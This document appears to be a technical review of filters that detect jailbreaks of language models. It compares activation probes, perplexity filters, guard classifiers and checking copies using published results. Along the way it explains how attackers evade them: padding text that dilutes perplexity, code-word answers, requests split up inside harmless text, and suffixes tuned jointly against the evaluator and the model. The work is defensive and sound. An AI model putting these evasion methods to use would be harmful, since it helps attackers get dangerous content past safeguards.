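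Even without such an attacker, a high average accuracy can hide the errors that matter. If successful jailbreaks make up 2% of the prompts for which a probe makes confident predictions, the probe can misclassify all the jailbreaks and still be 98% accurate on those prompts.

Ordinary attacks also change over time. *JailbreaksOverTime* (2025) collected ten months of real conversations with timestamps and found that detectors trained at one point in time eventually failed. Retraining a detector every week on its own labels reduced the share of jailbreaks it missed from 4% to 0.3%, while blocking 0.1% of harmless inputs. This worked because widely shared jailbreaks evolve slowly. Weekly retraining would do little against an attacker who uses a new jailbreak the day after finding it.

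### Training on successful attacks

Kirch, Weisser and colleagues (2024), in *What Features in Prompts Jailbreak LLMs?*, trained probes to predict whether a jailbreak attempt would work, which is what a susceptibility filter needs to predict. They applied 35 attack methods to 300 harmful requests, ran the resulting prompts on five open models from 2024, and used an automated grader to decide which answers were harmful. The probes took as input the last token's activations, averaged over all layers.

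On attack types that appeared in training, the probes were over 80% accurate for Llama-3.1-8B, Llama-3.2-3B and Ministral-8B, and at least 70% for Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-7B. Guessing would score 50%, because the researchers balanced successful and failed attacks. They then left each of the ten most successful attacks out of training in turn. Accuracy on the missing attack was often below 50%, and the average was typically under 70%. Only the Mistral model, which had no safety fine-tuning, gave consistently better results.

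A score below 50% means that some feature associated with success in the training attacks was associated with failure in the new one. Kirch and colleagues conclude that different jailbreaks work through different internal mechanisms. The features seem to affect the outcome, since shifting the activations toward what a probe associated with failure made the model refuse more. But an operator can't expect a probe to recognise a type of attack it wasn't trained on. All the prompts were harmful requests, so the accuracy figures don't show how often such a probe would block an innocent user.

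Luo, Deng and colleagues (2026) tested how much the choice of label matters in *Measuring the Wrong Thing*. They gave Llama-3.1-8B 100 harmful and 100 harmless requests, each once in plain words and once in a jailbreak wrapper. The model answered 5% of the harmful requests harmfully when they were in plain words and 27% when they were wrapped. One classifier, trained to detect harm, scored the prompts using the model's attention weights, which determine how much each token draws on the others.

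The researchers measured the classifier's performance with AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen positive example scores higher than a randomly chosen negative one. Random guessing gets 0.5 and perfect separation gets 1. The classifier got 0.936 when separating harmful requests from harmless ones on plain prompts, and 0.803 on wrapped ones. It got only 0.220 when separating wrapped attacks that worked from those that failed, which means it rated a failed attack as more dangerous than a successful one 78% of the time.

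| Wrapped harmless prompts and others blocked in error | Failed attacks blocked | Successful attacks blocked |
|---|---|---|
| 5.7% | 42.5% | 14.8% |
| 11.1% | 80.8% | 29.6% |

At the stricter setting in the second row, the filter still let through 19 of the 27 attacks that worked. Reversing the score would not help, because harmless prompts would then rank as the most dangerous.

One likely reason is that the model refuses the requests that look most harmful, so those it answers tend to look mild. The score was also reversed on plain harmful requests (AUROC 0.128), which fits this explanation, though only five of those requests succeeded. Luo and colleagues hypothesize that wrappers weaken the features a harm classifier uses and separately change whatever governs compliance. On a Mistral model that already answered 68% of the plain harmful requests, the score was not reversed but was close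 to useless.

A classifier trained on outcomes instead, using the same internal features, scored 0.930. It still scored 0.875 on a family of wrappers left out of training, much better than Kirch and colleagues' results would suggest. The two studies are compatible, since Luo and colleagues' wrappers were all templates around a shared set of requests, while Kirch and colleagues' attacks ranged from altered spelling to prompts with many worked examples. On a more varied set of 350 attacks from WildJailbreak, the classifier's score fell to 0.725, compared with 0.651 for a simple model based on the words in the prompt. The labels are also uncertain, since a second automated judge agreed with only 14 of the 27 successes.

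Prediction of success is possible without training a probe at all. Nuti, Franzmeyer and Henriques (2025), in *TuCo*, compare a chat model with the original model from which its developers trained it. At each layer, they split the output into what the original layer would have produced and the difference that later training made. With P and F for the sums of these two parts over all layers, at the last token of the prompt, the measure is

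TuCo = ‖F‖ / (‖P‖ + ‖F‖)

Safety training is part of F, so a low value suggests that safety training had little effect on this prompt. Three types of attack lowered the measure on all seven open models tested, and it was lower still when the attack succeeded. On a 13-billion-parameter Llama model, it predicted whether an attack would succeed with an AUROC of 0.87. An operator would need the original model's weights and have to run both versions of every layer on the prompt. Nuti and colleagues designed the measure for studying fine-tuning, not as a defence.

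Probes meant to predict a model's action can also pick up the subject of the prompt. In *Internal-State Probes Read the Situation, Not the Action*, features from a Llama model identified a prompt's domain almost perfectly, with a score of 0.999. The best probe for the model's future behaviour scored 0.801 and was only 5.1 percentage points more accurate than always guessing the most common outcome.

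### Probes that detect harm or jailbreak wording

Most activation-based filters predict a property of the prompt. *What Intermediate Layers Know* (2026), for example, detects jailbreak prompts from the model's uncertainty at its middle layers and explicitly does not cover whether they succeed. Such filters can still be useful, as a verdict on the prompt can, but they have trouble with disguised prompts.

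In *Before the Last Token*, Doda (2026) trained probes on plain harmful and harmless prompts. The test set contained harmful requests, with and without jailbreak templates, and harmless prompts chosen to sound sensitive. The models date from 2023 to 2025.

| Model | Plain requests caught | Wrapped requests caught | Harmless prompts flagged | Wrapped caught, using all tokens | Harmless flagged, using all tokens |
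|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 95.0% | 72.2% | 23.0% | 98.1% | 9.5% |
| Mistral-7B | 94.6% | 86.9% | 32.5% | 97.0% | 15.0% |
| OLMo3-7B | 95.0% | 63.6% | 36.0% | 97.0% | 6.0% |

The first three columns of results come from a probe on the last token. When Doda ran the same probe on earlier tokens, it reacted to the harmful request inside the wrapper in every missed attack where the request could be located, but the signal faded by the end of the prompt. Blocking any prompt with one high-scoring token did not work because it also flagged every harmless prompt. The last two columns come from a statistical model of how activations change over the user's text, which compares each sequence with those of typical harmful and harmless prompts. It caught most of the missed attacks and raised fewer false alarms. Doda presents it as a diagnostic tool and did not test it against an adaptive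 attacker.

Larger models seem to make hidden harm easier to detect. Wu and Wei (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes*, trained probes on 20 base models, which have not yet had chat training, with between 0.5 and 72 billion parameters. They define a probe's error E as 1 − AUROC and find that, with enough training labels, it follows a power law in the number of parameters N:

E(N) = A × N^(−α)

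α was 0.22 for judging whether statements are true with Qwen2.5 models, so doubling the model's size cut the error by about 14%. Larger models also needed fewer labels to approach their lowest error. The law also held, with different constants, for a jailbreak task that pairs each harmful request with a harmless counterpart in the same wrapper. The label in that task is whether the hidden request is harmful. A developer could use the law to plan a harm detector for a larger model, but not to predict which attacks would work.

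In *Jailbreaking Leaves a Trace*, Kadali and Papalexakis (2026) give each layer of a model a "susceptibility" score. They break the activations down into a few recurring patterns and train a classifier for each layer to tell jailbreak prompts from harmless ones. A high score means that jailbreak text is easy to recognise at that layer, so the name can be misleading. Kadali and Papalexakis say that a high score does not show that the layer causes the jailbreak.

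For each prompt, the system skips the layers with high scores instead of blocking the input. On a version of Llama 3.1 8B whose safety training had been removed, this stopped 78% of jailbreak attempts and preserved normal behaviour on 94% of harmless prompts. Removing the safety training kept the model's own refusals from inflating the result, but the test does not show how much the method would add to a model that still has that training.

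### JBShield and its replacement

JBShield, the detector based on separate "toxic" and "jailbreak" concepts, flags a prompt only when both signals exceed their thresholds, so an attacker can evade it by suppressing either one. Its developers had reported a 0% success rate on Llama-3-8B, a 2024 model, for automated suffix attacks adapted to evade it. In *Revisiting JBShield*, Derya and Sunar (2026) used knowledge of the detector to build a stronger attack. It succeeded 46.2% of the time on average over five configurations, and 53.4% in the best one. JBShield can also alter the model's activations to restore a refusal, but with that feature on, the attack still succeeded up to 30.7% of the time. Recalibrating the detector with different numbers of examples did not fix the problem.

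Derya and Sunar's replacement measures how closely the activations align with the refusal direction at several layers and token positions. This gives 15 numbers for each prompt, f(x). From ordinary harmless and harmful prompts, the defender estimates the typical values μ and how they vary together, Σ. The detector then looks for outliers using the Mahalanobis distance, which in its standard form is

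d(x) = √[(f(x) − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (f(x) − μ)]

A deviation counts for more in directions where ordinary prompts rarely vary. The reference data includes plain harmful requests, so the detector can pass them on for the model to refuse. The detector needs no examples of jailbreaks, but it could also mistake an unusual harmless prompt for one.

The new detector separated the attack that had beaten JBShield from ordinary prompts with an AUROC of 0.99. Against an attacker with full knowledge of the new defence, the best attack succeeded 7% of the time and took 13 times as much computation. Derya and Sunar attribute this to the difficulty of suppressing refusal while evading detection, since suppressing refusal tends to disturb the pattern that the detector checks. Their explanation is reasonable, but they measured the 7% on their own defence, as JBShield's designers did with their 0%, and they tested only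 one family of attacks.

### How vulnerable is the whole model?

Estimating a model's average vulnerability is easier than predicting the outcome for one input. Helm and colleagues estimate this average without reading activations, using test prompts that they call "probes". They convert each model's answers into vectors and place models with similar answers near each other. They then predict a new model's attack success rate from the known rates of its neighbours.

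Their collection covered 82 models from 24 providers, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and 2,622 attack prompts. With only 50 prompts, about 98% fewer than the full test, their best simple method identified the most vulnerable quarter of models with a combined precision and recall score of 0.94, compared with about 0.25 for random ranking. The method gave 84% of the weight to the new model's measured success rate on those 50 prompts. Comparison with other models helped most when there were five prompts or fewer. Harmless test prompts worked about as well as typical harmful ones, so a developer may be able to roughly estimate a model's vulnerability without sending any attacks.

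This average can help an operator choose a model or check whether a new system prompt has made a model more vulnerable. It does not show which inputs a filter should block, because two models with the same average may fail on different attacks.

The average still affects how to interpret a probe. Suppose a probe correctly identifies 80% of successful attacks and 80% of failed ones, roughly what Kirch and colleagues achieved on familiar attacks. In their data, the median attack method worked 4% of the time on Llama-3.1-8B and 26% on the Mistral model. At those rates, Bayes' rule gives a flagged attack a 14% chance of working on the first model and a 58% chance on the second. A probe trained on equal numbers of successes and failures would give the same score in both cases, so the operator has to correct the score for the model's actual failure rate before comparing it with the threshold t.

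## Comparison with guard classifiers and perplexity filters

Most of the filters described so far query the deployed model, a copy of it or a small stand-in. Perplexity filters and guard classifiers examine only the text of the input. Their output is the same whichever model they protect, so they cannot estimate how susceptible that model is to a jailbreak. They may still block most attacks, so an operator who already runs one needs a reason to add a checking copy.

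### Perplexity filters

Perplexity measures how badly a language model predicts a text. For a text x of t tokens, the formula is

PPL(x) = exp[ −(1/t) × Σᵢ log p(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁) ]

Here p is the probability that the scoring model assigns to each token, given the tokens before it. If every token has a probability of 0.1, the perplexity is 10, the same as if each token were picked at random from ten equally likely options. The filter blocks any prompt whose perplexity exceeds a threshold.

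Automated searches such as GCG choose tokens for their effect on the deployed model, whether or not they make sense together, so the suffixes look random and have very high perplexity. For example, suppose a request has 20 tokens with a probability of 0.1 each, and the suffix after it has 20 tokens with a probability of 0.0001 each. The request has a perplexity of 10 and the suffix 10,000. Together they score √(10 × 10,000), or about 316, so a filter with a threshold of 200 would flag the prompt. But if the attacker adds 160 tokens of ordinary text before the suffix, also with a probability of 0.1 each, the score for the whole prompt drops to about 20. Windowed scoring avoids this dilution by splitting the prompt into short chunks and checking each one. A ten-token window inside the suffix still scores 10,000, however long the rest of the prompt is.

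Alon and Kamfonas (2023), in *Detecting Language Model Attacks with Perplexity*, measured the perplexity of prompts with GPT-2, a small model from 2019. Nearly 90% of their GCG attacks scored above 1,000, but some of their roughly 175,000 ordinary prompts scored ten times higher than the attacks. These were often single words or short phrases, especially ones with code, mathematics, misspellings or languages other than English. Suffix attacks are long, so Alon and Kamfonas trained a classifier on both perplexity and length. It caught 355 of the 359 suffix attacks in the test set but missed all 23 human-written jailbreaks, which read like normal prose.

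Jain, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2023), in *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models*, tested both kinds of scoring on five open models of that year. They set the threshold at the highest perplexity of any plainly worded harmful request in their dataset, so these requests always pass. At most 1% of suffix attacks got through. On average, whole-prompt scoring also blocked 6.3% of harmless instructions, and scoring in ten-token windows blocked 8.9%. Jain and colleagues considered this too many for a filter used alone, and suggested sending high-perplexity prompts to another defence instead of discarding them.

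In 2026 tests by Cai and colleagues, a perplexity filter with a threshold of 175.6 blocked 12% of harmless prompts, compared with 2% for LlamaGuard 2 and the draft-model filter, but it missed fewer attacks than the other filters for some combinations of attack and model. In their 2025 survey of guardrails, Wang and colleagues set the threshold as Jain and colleagues had, but with a different scoring model and dataset. Their filter had the lowest false positive rate of 13 guardrails on harmless prompts that sound toxic, but it let through 62% of GCG attacks and every prompt from eight other attacks. Raising the threshold blocks fewer harmless prompts but lets more attacks through, and no reasonable threshold stops an attack written in ordinary prose.

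*Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) reports the same pattern for Google's Gemini 1.5 models. A perplexity filter worked extremely well against an attack that produces unreadable strings but poorly against one that produces readable text. The filter may add almost no computation, because a model computes token probabilities anyway.

Newer automated attacks produce fluent suffixes that match the perplexity of normal prompts. Alshaalan and Rodrigues (2026), in *Detecting Fluent Optimization-Based Adversarial Prompts via Sequential Entropy Changes*, note that windowed scores can still spike on these suffixes, but a single spike may also come from a name or a line of code. They propose looking for a lasting change in entropy, a measure of the model's uncertainty about the next token. Their test adapts a method from industrial quality control called CUSUM.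 In its standard form, with zᵢ for how far the measurement at step i is above normal and k for a small allowance, the running total is

Sᵢ = max(0, Sᵢ₋₁ + zᵢ − k)

An isolated spike raises S briefly before normal tokens bring it back to zero. A long run of slightly unusual tokens keeps raising S until it passes the alarm level. This method might catch fluent suffixes, but a hand-written role-play has no suffix to detect.

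### How developers train guard classifiers

Guard classifiers can recognise a harmful request in ordinary prose because developers train them on labelled examples of harmful and harmless text. Most are language models fine-tuned to output a label. According to the survey by Wang and colleagues, Llama Guard also names the category of harm, and WildGuard reports whether the prompt is harmful, whether the answer is harmful and whether the model refused. GuardReasoner writes out its reasoning before giving a label, which makes it slower. Prompt Guard is a much smaller classifier that looks for jailbreak attempts and injected instructions.

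*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes the training in more detail. The developer first writes a "constitution", a plain-language list of what users may and may not ask for. In the paper's example, users may ask about high-school chemistry but not about how to acquire restricted chemicals. A language model that hasn't been trained to refuse then writes requests and answers for each category, and another model removes any accidental refusals. The developer translates and paraphrases the examples, adds jailbreak wording, and has a model generate further attacks. The developer then adds a large pool of harmless requests and fine-tunes a language model on the whole set. To cover a new danger, the developer can edit the constitution and generate new data.

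A verdict prompt could contain the same constitution, and Anthropic tried prompted classifiers first. Sharma and colleagues preferred fine-tuning because it let them correct particular weaknesses through training and run the classifier with less compute. However, training takes work, and a guard may not detect an attack that differs from its training examples.

### Guards on attacks they have not seen

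Young (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks*, tested ten public guards on 1,445 prompts. Of these, 1,300 came from published datasets, and the other 145 were new and mostly presented harmful requests as business or research questions. The table shows five of the guards.

| Guard | Harmless prompts allowed | Harmful prompts blocked | Accuracy on public prompts | Accuracy on new prompts |
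|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard-8B | 91.2% | 82.0% | 91.0% | 33.8% |
| WildGuard-7B | 91.8% | 78.0% | 87.1% | 41.5% |
| LlamaGuard-3-1B | 64.1% | 57.6% | 60.9% | 51.0% |
| Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B | 65.7% | 49.9% | 56.2% | 49.7% |
| LlamaGuard-3-8B | 97.3% | 21.8% | 51.1% | 24.8% |

Young's scores for the public and new prompt sets are not directly comparable, which weakens the conclusion that every guard got substantially worse on new attacks. The published totals imply that the public set had 800 harmful and 500 harmless prompts, while the new set had 135 harmful and only 10 harmless. Because harmless prompts make up a smaller share of the new set, a lenient guard scores worse on it even if it detects attacks equally well. This explains nearly all of LlamaGuard-3-8B's 26-point drop, since it blocked about a fifth of the harmful prompts in each set. Qwen3Guard did get worse at detecting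 attacks, blocking about 90% of the harmful public prompts but only roughly a third of the harmful new ones.

Qwen3Guard's developers may have trained it on the same public datasets. Young acknowledges that this is unproven, and the new prompts may just be harder. The margin of error on 145 prompts is also fairly wide, at 8.2 percentage points either way. Some labels are debatable too. One of the paper's examples of a new attack is a question about what security mechanisms protect against social engineering, which many people could have a good reason to ask. The test measured whether the guards' classifications matched the labels, not whether the prompts would have drawn harmful answers from a chatbot.

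Two of the guards sometimes answered the request instead of classifying it, Nemotron-Safety-8B in 13.6% of its responses and Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B in 11.1%. Users would not see these answers if the guard's output went only to the filter, but the filter would still need a rule for prompts that get no verdict. That rule matters a great deal for Granite, which blocked 49.9% of harmful prompts and explicitly allowed 12.5%. This implies that it gave no usable verdict on more than a third. A checking copy could fail the same way, because it is also a chatbot that has to follow instructions to classify.

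Simple disguises can get harmful requests past a guard. In *AdaptiveGuard*, Yang, Fu and colleagues (2025) tested an 8-billion-parameter Llama Guard on 100 plain harmful requests, and it blocked 72%. It blocked 50% when they wrapped the requests in a template, 20% when they hid them in computer code and 12% when they encoded them as strings of letters and digits. These figures count every disguised prompt as an attack, including any that a chatbot would not have understood.

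Yang and colleagues built a guard on GPT-2 that detects prompts unlike its training data and retrains on them. It needed a median of two updates to reach its best detection rate on a new type of attack, compared with four for Llama Guard when they retrained it the same way. Like weekly retraining, this method does little against the first attackers to use a new disguise.

### Constitutional Classifiers and their successor

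Sharma and colleagues at Anthropic invited 405 people to attack a prototype of the company's guard classifiers, with rewards of up to $15,000. The participants looked for a universal jailbreak, a single strategy that would get detailed answers to all ten forbidden questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. In an estimated total of more than 3,000 hours, nobody got answers to all ten with even half the detail that an unprotected model would give. However, the prototype refused too many harmless requests to be practical. With a later version, the system refused over 95% of automated jailbreak attempts of kinds left out of training, compared with 14% without the classifiers. This version added 0.38 percentage points to the refusal rate on real traffic and 23.7% to the cost of running the model. Anthropic has since reported that participants in a bug bounty programme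 found one universal jailbreak.

These results don't show how well an input filter works alone, because a second classifier read the answer as the model wrote it. In further tests, attackers got past the input classifier by scattering pieces of a harmful request through harmless text, and past the output classifier by having the model answer in code words. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) replaced the two classifiers with one that reads the answer together with the prompt. The code words are easier to recognise next to the instructions that define them.

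Reading everything with a larger model costs more, so Cunningham and colleagues added a cheaper first check. In the final version, a linear probe reads the activations of the deployed model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, throughout the exchange. If the probe's score is high enough, a guard fine-tuned from the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 examines the exchange as well, and the system combines the two scores:

z = 0.55 × z(probe) + 0.45 × z(guard)

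Only about 5.5% of traffic reaches the guard. By the paper's estimate, a probe on every layer of a 27-billion-parameter model needs about 377,000 operations per token, while a separate 4-billion-parameter guard needs about 8 billion. The probe and guard together also worked better on saved attacks than either alone, because they tended to make different mistakes.

| System | Compute, relative to the two-classifier system | Serious weaknesses found | Attack attempts | Real traffic refused |
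|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100% | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073% |
| One classifier for the whole exchange | 150% | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Small classifier, then a larger one | 27.8% | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then probe and guard | 3.5% | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% |

An attack counts as a serious weakness here if it gets answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions with at least half the detail of an unprotected model. Participants spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the final system and found one such attack. No attack got answers to all eight questions. One success in 198,000 attempts is too few to measure the rate precisely, and the true rate could be as high as 0.028 per thousand, above the 0.019 measured for the separate classifiers. For the system with two classifiers in sequence, experts outside the reward programme found universal jailbreaks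 using automated tools and a lot of effort.

The size of the drop in refusals depends on the baseline. Cunningham and colleagues compare their 0.05% refusal rate with the 0.38% that Sharma and colleagues reported, but their rebuilt version of the older design refused only 0.073% of traffic. The reduction in compute is much clearer. If the original overhead was 23.7%, 3.5% of that is less than 1% extra compute.

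Some attacks that get past the classifiers also make the deployed model less useful to the attacker. Cunningham and colleagues tested two ways of splitting up requests and disguising answers. Claude Opus 4 normally answered 74.2% of difficult science questions correctly, but only 32.3% with one method and 49% with the other. An attacker who needs accurate technical instructions may therefore gain less from a successful jailbreak than the attack success rate suggests.

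### Guards and prompted models on the same attacks

In the 2024 suffix tests by Brown and colleagues, the prompted general-purpose models did better than specialised guards. The attacks on Vicuna-7B worked 95% of the time with no filter and never behind a prompted model. They worked 85% of the time behind OpenAI's moderation API, 16% behind Perspective (which scores text for toxicity) and 8% behind Llama Guard 2. Brown and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning may have made Llama Guard 2 worse at handling unnatural text than Llama 3, the prompted model it is based on.

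This result doesn't show how today's systems would rank, because everything in the test dates from 2024 or earlier and developers have since replaced most of it. The test used one dataset and one kind of attack, with suffixes that nobody had tuned against the filters. The prompted models may have reacted to the strange text instead of the harm. Brown and colleagues also compared the filters at one setting each, not at equal false positive rates.

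Wang and colleagues, some of whom also developed SelfDefend, tested a wider range of attacks on the 2024 model Llama-3-8B-Instruct. They counted an attack as successful only if GPT-4o gave the answer the highest score for harm. The table shows averages for filters that read the prompt. Its last column leaves out X-Teaming, an attack that adapts over several messages and succeeded at least 90% of the time against each of these filters.

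| Filter | Attack prompts allowed | Attacks that succeed | Attacks that succeed, without X-Teaming |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 23.7% | 15.2% |
| Perplexity filter | 95.8% | 23.9% | 14.9% |
| Llama Guard | 70.4% | 22.7% | 14.2% |
| Prompt Guard | 59.7% | 16.3% | 7.0% |
| SelfDefend, direct question | 42.5% | 16.0% | 5.9% |
| SelfDefend, intent question | 36.1% | 15.0% | 5.1% |
| WildGuard | 35.2% | 14.3% | 4.1% |
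| GuardReasoner | 28.0% | 13.5% | 3.7% |

SelfDefend's second model did better than Llama Guard and Prompt Guard but slightly worse than WildGuard and GuardReasoner, so neither approach is better in general. SelfDefend's direct question had the highest false positive rate on harmless prompts that sound toxic, at 22.1%. GuardReasoner, which stopped the most attacks, was among the slowest and used the most memory.

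Llama Guard blocked nearly 30% of the attack prompts but hardly reduced the number of successful attacks. The difference is especially clear on GCG prompts, where it blocked 61% but only lowered the success rate from 13% to 10%. The deployed model would apparently have refused most of the blocked prompts anyway. A high detection rate on attack prompts can therefore greatly exaggerate how much protection a guard adds to a safety-trained model.

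Wang and colleagues also rank the guardrails by averaging their scores for attack success, attack prompts allowed, delay, memory use and false positives. Prompt Guard ranks first, mainly because it is small and fast, even though it allows about 60% of attack prompts. An operator who cares more about preventing dangerous answers than about saving memory would rank them differently.

### When most blocked inputs are harmless

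A false positive rate of 2% sounds low, but attacks are rare in ordinary traffic. Let π be the share of inputs that are attacks, D the share of attacks that the filter blocks, and F its false positive rate. By Bayes' rule, the share of blocked inputs that are attacks is

πD / [πD + (1 − π)F]

Suppose one input in 1,000 is an attack and the filter blocks 99% of attacks. The table shows what happens to a million inputs at three false positive rates.

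| False positive rate | Attacks blocked | Harmless inputs blocked | Share of blocked inputs that are attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12% | 990 | 119,880 | 0.8% |
| 2% | 990 | 19,980 | 4.7% |
| 0.05% | 990 | about 500 | 66% |

Cai and colleagues measured the 12% and 2% false positive rates on harmless prompts, for a perplexity filter and LlamaGuard 2 respectively. The 99% detection rate is an assumption, and a generous one for either filter. At a 2% false positive rate, more than 95% of the people who see a refusal from the filter have done nothing wrong. The lowest rate matches the share of real traffic that Anthropic's latest system refused. Some of those refusals were presumably correct, so the system's false positive rate should be lower than that.

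These numbers also limit what an operator can do about repeat offenders. With a 2% false positive rate, someone who sends 1,000 ordinary messages will trigger about 20 blocks. Suspending accounts after a few dozen blocks would eventually lock out many of the service's most active users.

Running two checks in sequence can reduce both false positives and compute. Suppose a filter that takes little compute flags 12% of harmless inputs and passes only flagged inputs to a checking copy, which wrongly blocks 2% of those. The combined false positive rate is 0.24%, and the operator runs the copy on about an eighth of the traffic. If each check catches 99% of attacks, about 29% of blocked inputs are now attacks. This assumes that the two checks make independent mistakes, although a harmless question about poisons might well trigger both. The first check also has to flag the attack, so a perplexity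 filter is a poor choice, because a readable jailbreak would never reach the copy. A probe or a small guard, which Anthropic has used in this position, at least responds to the content.

### What each method needs

Developers often update their deployed models. A checking copy gets the same new weights, so its forecasts and trial runs reflect the new behaviour without extra training. The operator still has to retest the filter, because an update can change how the copy responds to its instructions or how often it outputs "yes". A probe depends on the activations of one model, so the developer has to refit it after an update. Guard classifiers and perplexity filters that use a separate model keep working as before, but they don't account for new weaknesses in the deployed model.

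The false positive figures in the table come from different test sets, so they show the range for each method but cannot be compared closely.

| Method | Question it answers | Training needed | Delay | False positives | After a model update | Known weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forecast by a copy | Would the deployed model refuse this? | None required | One short reply | No published rate for a jailbreak filter | The copy updates too; test its accuracy again | Often predicts refusal where the model complies |
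| Verdict by a copy | Is this harmful or manipulative? | None | One short reply, or up to 25 reasoned ones; can overlap with the answer | 0% to 6.5% of ordinary prompts | The copy updates too; test the instructions again | Coherent role-play, and text addressed to the judge |
| Trial run on a copy | What does the model do with this input? | None for the copy, but it needs a judge | About as long as a full answer; around a second with small draft models | Depends on the judge; 2% with draft models | The copy updates too | Attacks that work only occasionally |
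| Activation probe | Do the activations resemble those of known attacks, or of attacks that worked? | Labelled prompts, sometimes fewer than 1,000 | Almost none | 23% to 36% of sensitive-sounding prompts in one study of last-token probes | Fit the probe again | Types of attack missing from its training data |
| Guard classifier | Does this text belong to a forbidden category? | A large labelled dataset | Usually under half a second; longer if it reasons first | 0.6% to 36% of harmless prompts across Young's ten guards | No retraining required, but it misses changes in the model's weaknesses | New disguises and professional-sounding requests |
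| Probe and guard together, as in Constitutional Classifiers++ | Does this exchange contain forbidden content? | A constitution and synthetic data | Very little for most traffic | At most 0.05% of real traffic | Fit the probe again and check the combined score | Covers only the dangers in its constitution |
| Perplexity filter | Is this text improbable? | None, apart from choosing a threshold | Almost none | 6% to 12% of ordinary instructions in most tests | None required with a separate scoring model | Any attack in fluent language |

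## Attackers who target both copies

Most published tests of checking copies use attacks aimed only at the deployed model. An attacker who knows about the filter needs one input that gets past the checking copy and also draws a harmful answer from the deployed model. Let a(x) be the probability that the filter allows input x. The two copies sample their outputs separately, so the chance that a single attempt succeeds is

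J(x) = a(x) × s(x)

where s(x) is the deployed model's susceptibility. The attacker looks for the input with the highest J(x). The product applies to one input at a time, not to averages over many inputs.

### How the filter's question changes the attack

A verdict filter gives the same weights two sets of instructions. The checking copy treats x as text to assess, while the deployed model treats it as a request. Because the instructions change the model's activations, the same input could produce "safe" from the checking copy and a harmful answer from the deployed model. Repeating the check, as DATDP does, doesn't help if the checking copy nearly always outputs "safe" for that input.

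A trial run on an identical copy is much harder to attack, because the two aims conflict. Suppose the copy has the same context as the deployed model, both always choose the most probable next token, and the judge makes no mistakes. The copy then writes the same answer that the deployed model would write, so the filter blocks every input that would succeed. An attacker has to break one of these conditions:

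- If the models sample their answers, the attacker can use a weak jailbreak, though with 20 trials and a perfect judge this works on at most 1.8% of attempts.
- If the copy lacks part of the context, such as an earlier message or a document, the input can depend on the missing part.
- If the judge makes mistakes, the attacker can ask for the harmful answer in a form that the judge accepts.

When a filter asks the copy to predict whether the model would refuse a prompt, the attacker's task depends on how the filter uses the answer. If it blocks predicted refusals and passes everything else, an ordinary jailbreak is enough. If it instead passes predicted refusals, the attacker also needs the copy to wrongly predict a refusal.

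### Joint attacks on a verdict filter

In 2024, Brown and colleagues tested joint attacks on Vicuna-7B and an evaluator that read only the prompt. They searched for suffixes that would make Vicuna-7B answer 100 harmful requests and make the evaluator label the same prompts safe. One search worked on the two aims in turn, and another combined their losses, which measure how far a prompt is from achieving each aim.

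| Evaluator | Search | Works on Vicuna with no filter | Evaluator blocks | Passes the evaluator and works |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna | In turn | 61% | 5% | 59% |
| Vicuna | Combined loss | 81% | 31% | 57% |
| Llama 2 | In turn | 16% | 37% | 14% |
| Llama 2 | Combined loss | 27% | 0% | 27% |

Suffixes tuned against only the deployed model worked on 95% of requests when there was no filter, but on none when a second copy of Vicuna checked the prompts. Tuning them against both copies raised the success rate with the filter to 59%. When Llama 2 checked the prompts instead, the best joint attack worked on 27% of requests.

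Even with a 59% attack success rate, the filtered system did better than the unfiltered one, at 95%, but little of the improvement came from the evaluator blocking prompts. In the first row, it stopped only two of the 61 prompts that jailbroke Vicuna. Attack success fell mainly because suffixes that also had to get past the evaluator were worse at jailbreaking Vicuna. This effect was stronger with Llama 2 as the evaluator. Prompts optimized with the combined loss got past Llama 2 on all 100 requests, but Vicuna complied with only 27.

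The results in the table could mean that a copy is easier to attack than a different model, but they could also reflect Vicuna's safety behaviour, which is weaker than Llama 2's. The joint attacks on prompts did not include Llama 2 checking its own inputs, a test that would have helped to separate the two explanations.

The experiment used only 100 requests, so the 95% confidence interval around 59% runs from about 49% to 68%, and the models date from 2023. Brown and colleagues counted any answer without refusal words as harmful, so some of the successes may have been useless to an attacker. But they describe their attacks as baseline demonstrations and acknowledge that stronger ones may exist.

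Their search also uses gradients, so the attacker needs the weights of both models, or just one set if the models are identical. Suffixes can transfer to a closed evaluator, but the evidence for this is weak. When GPT-4 was the evaluator and read both the prompt and the answer, suffixes tuned on Vicuna succeeded 10% of the time. The paper describes this as a rise from zero, but elsewhere it reports a 7% success rate for ordinary suffixes in the same setting.

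Brown and colleagues also attacked evaluators that read only the answer, like the judge in a trial run. The attacker can still influence such a judge by using the prompt to shape what the deployed model writes. When Vicuna both answered and judged, this raised the attack's success rate from zero to 67%. When Llama 2 did both, the rate rose from 1% to 21%. Showing the judge the prompt as well as the answer reduced these rates to 21% and 6%. A judge that never sees the attacker's text is therefore still vulnerable, and in these tests seeing the prompt helped the judge more than it hurt.

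### Is a clear prompt easy to judge?

Armstrong and colleagues argue that a prompt clear enough for the deployed model to follow should also be clear enough for the evaluator to recognise as harmful, which is a reason to expect joint attacks to fail.

The filter's developers estimate that it makes Best-of-N jailbreaking about 500 times harder. Without the filter, that attack succeeded on 78% of requests to Claude 3.5 Sonnet with 10,000 scrambled versions of each, so reaching the same rate with the filter would take about five million versions per request. An operator would probably notice long before then. But the estimate assumes that the attacker keeps scrambling prompts at random. An attacker who searches for prompts that pass the filter, or reuses one that has already passed, needs far fewer attempts.

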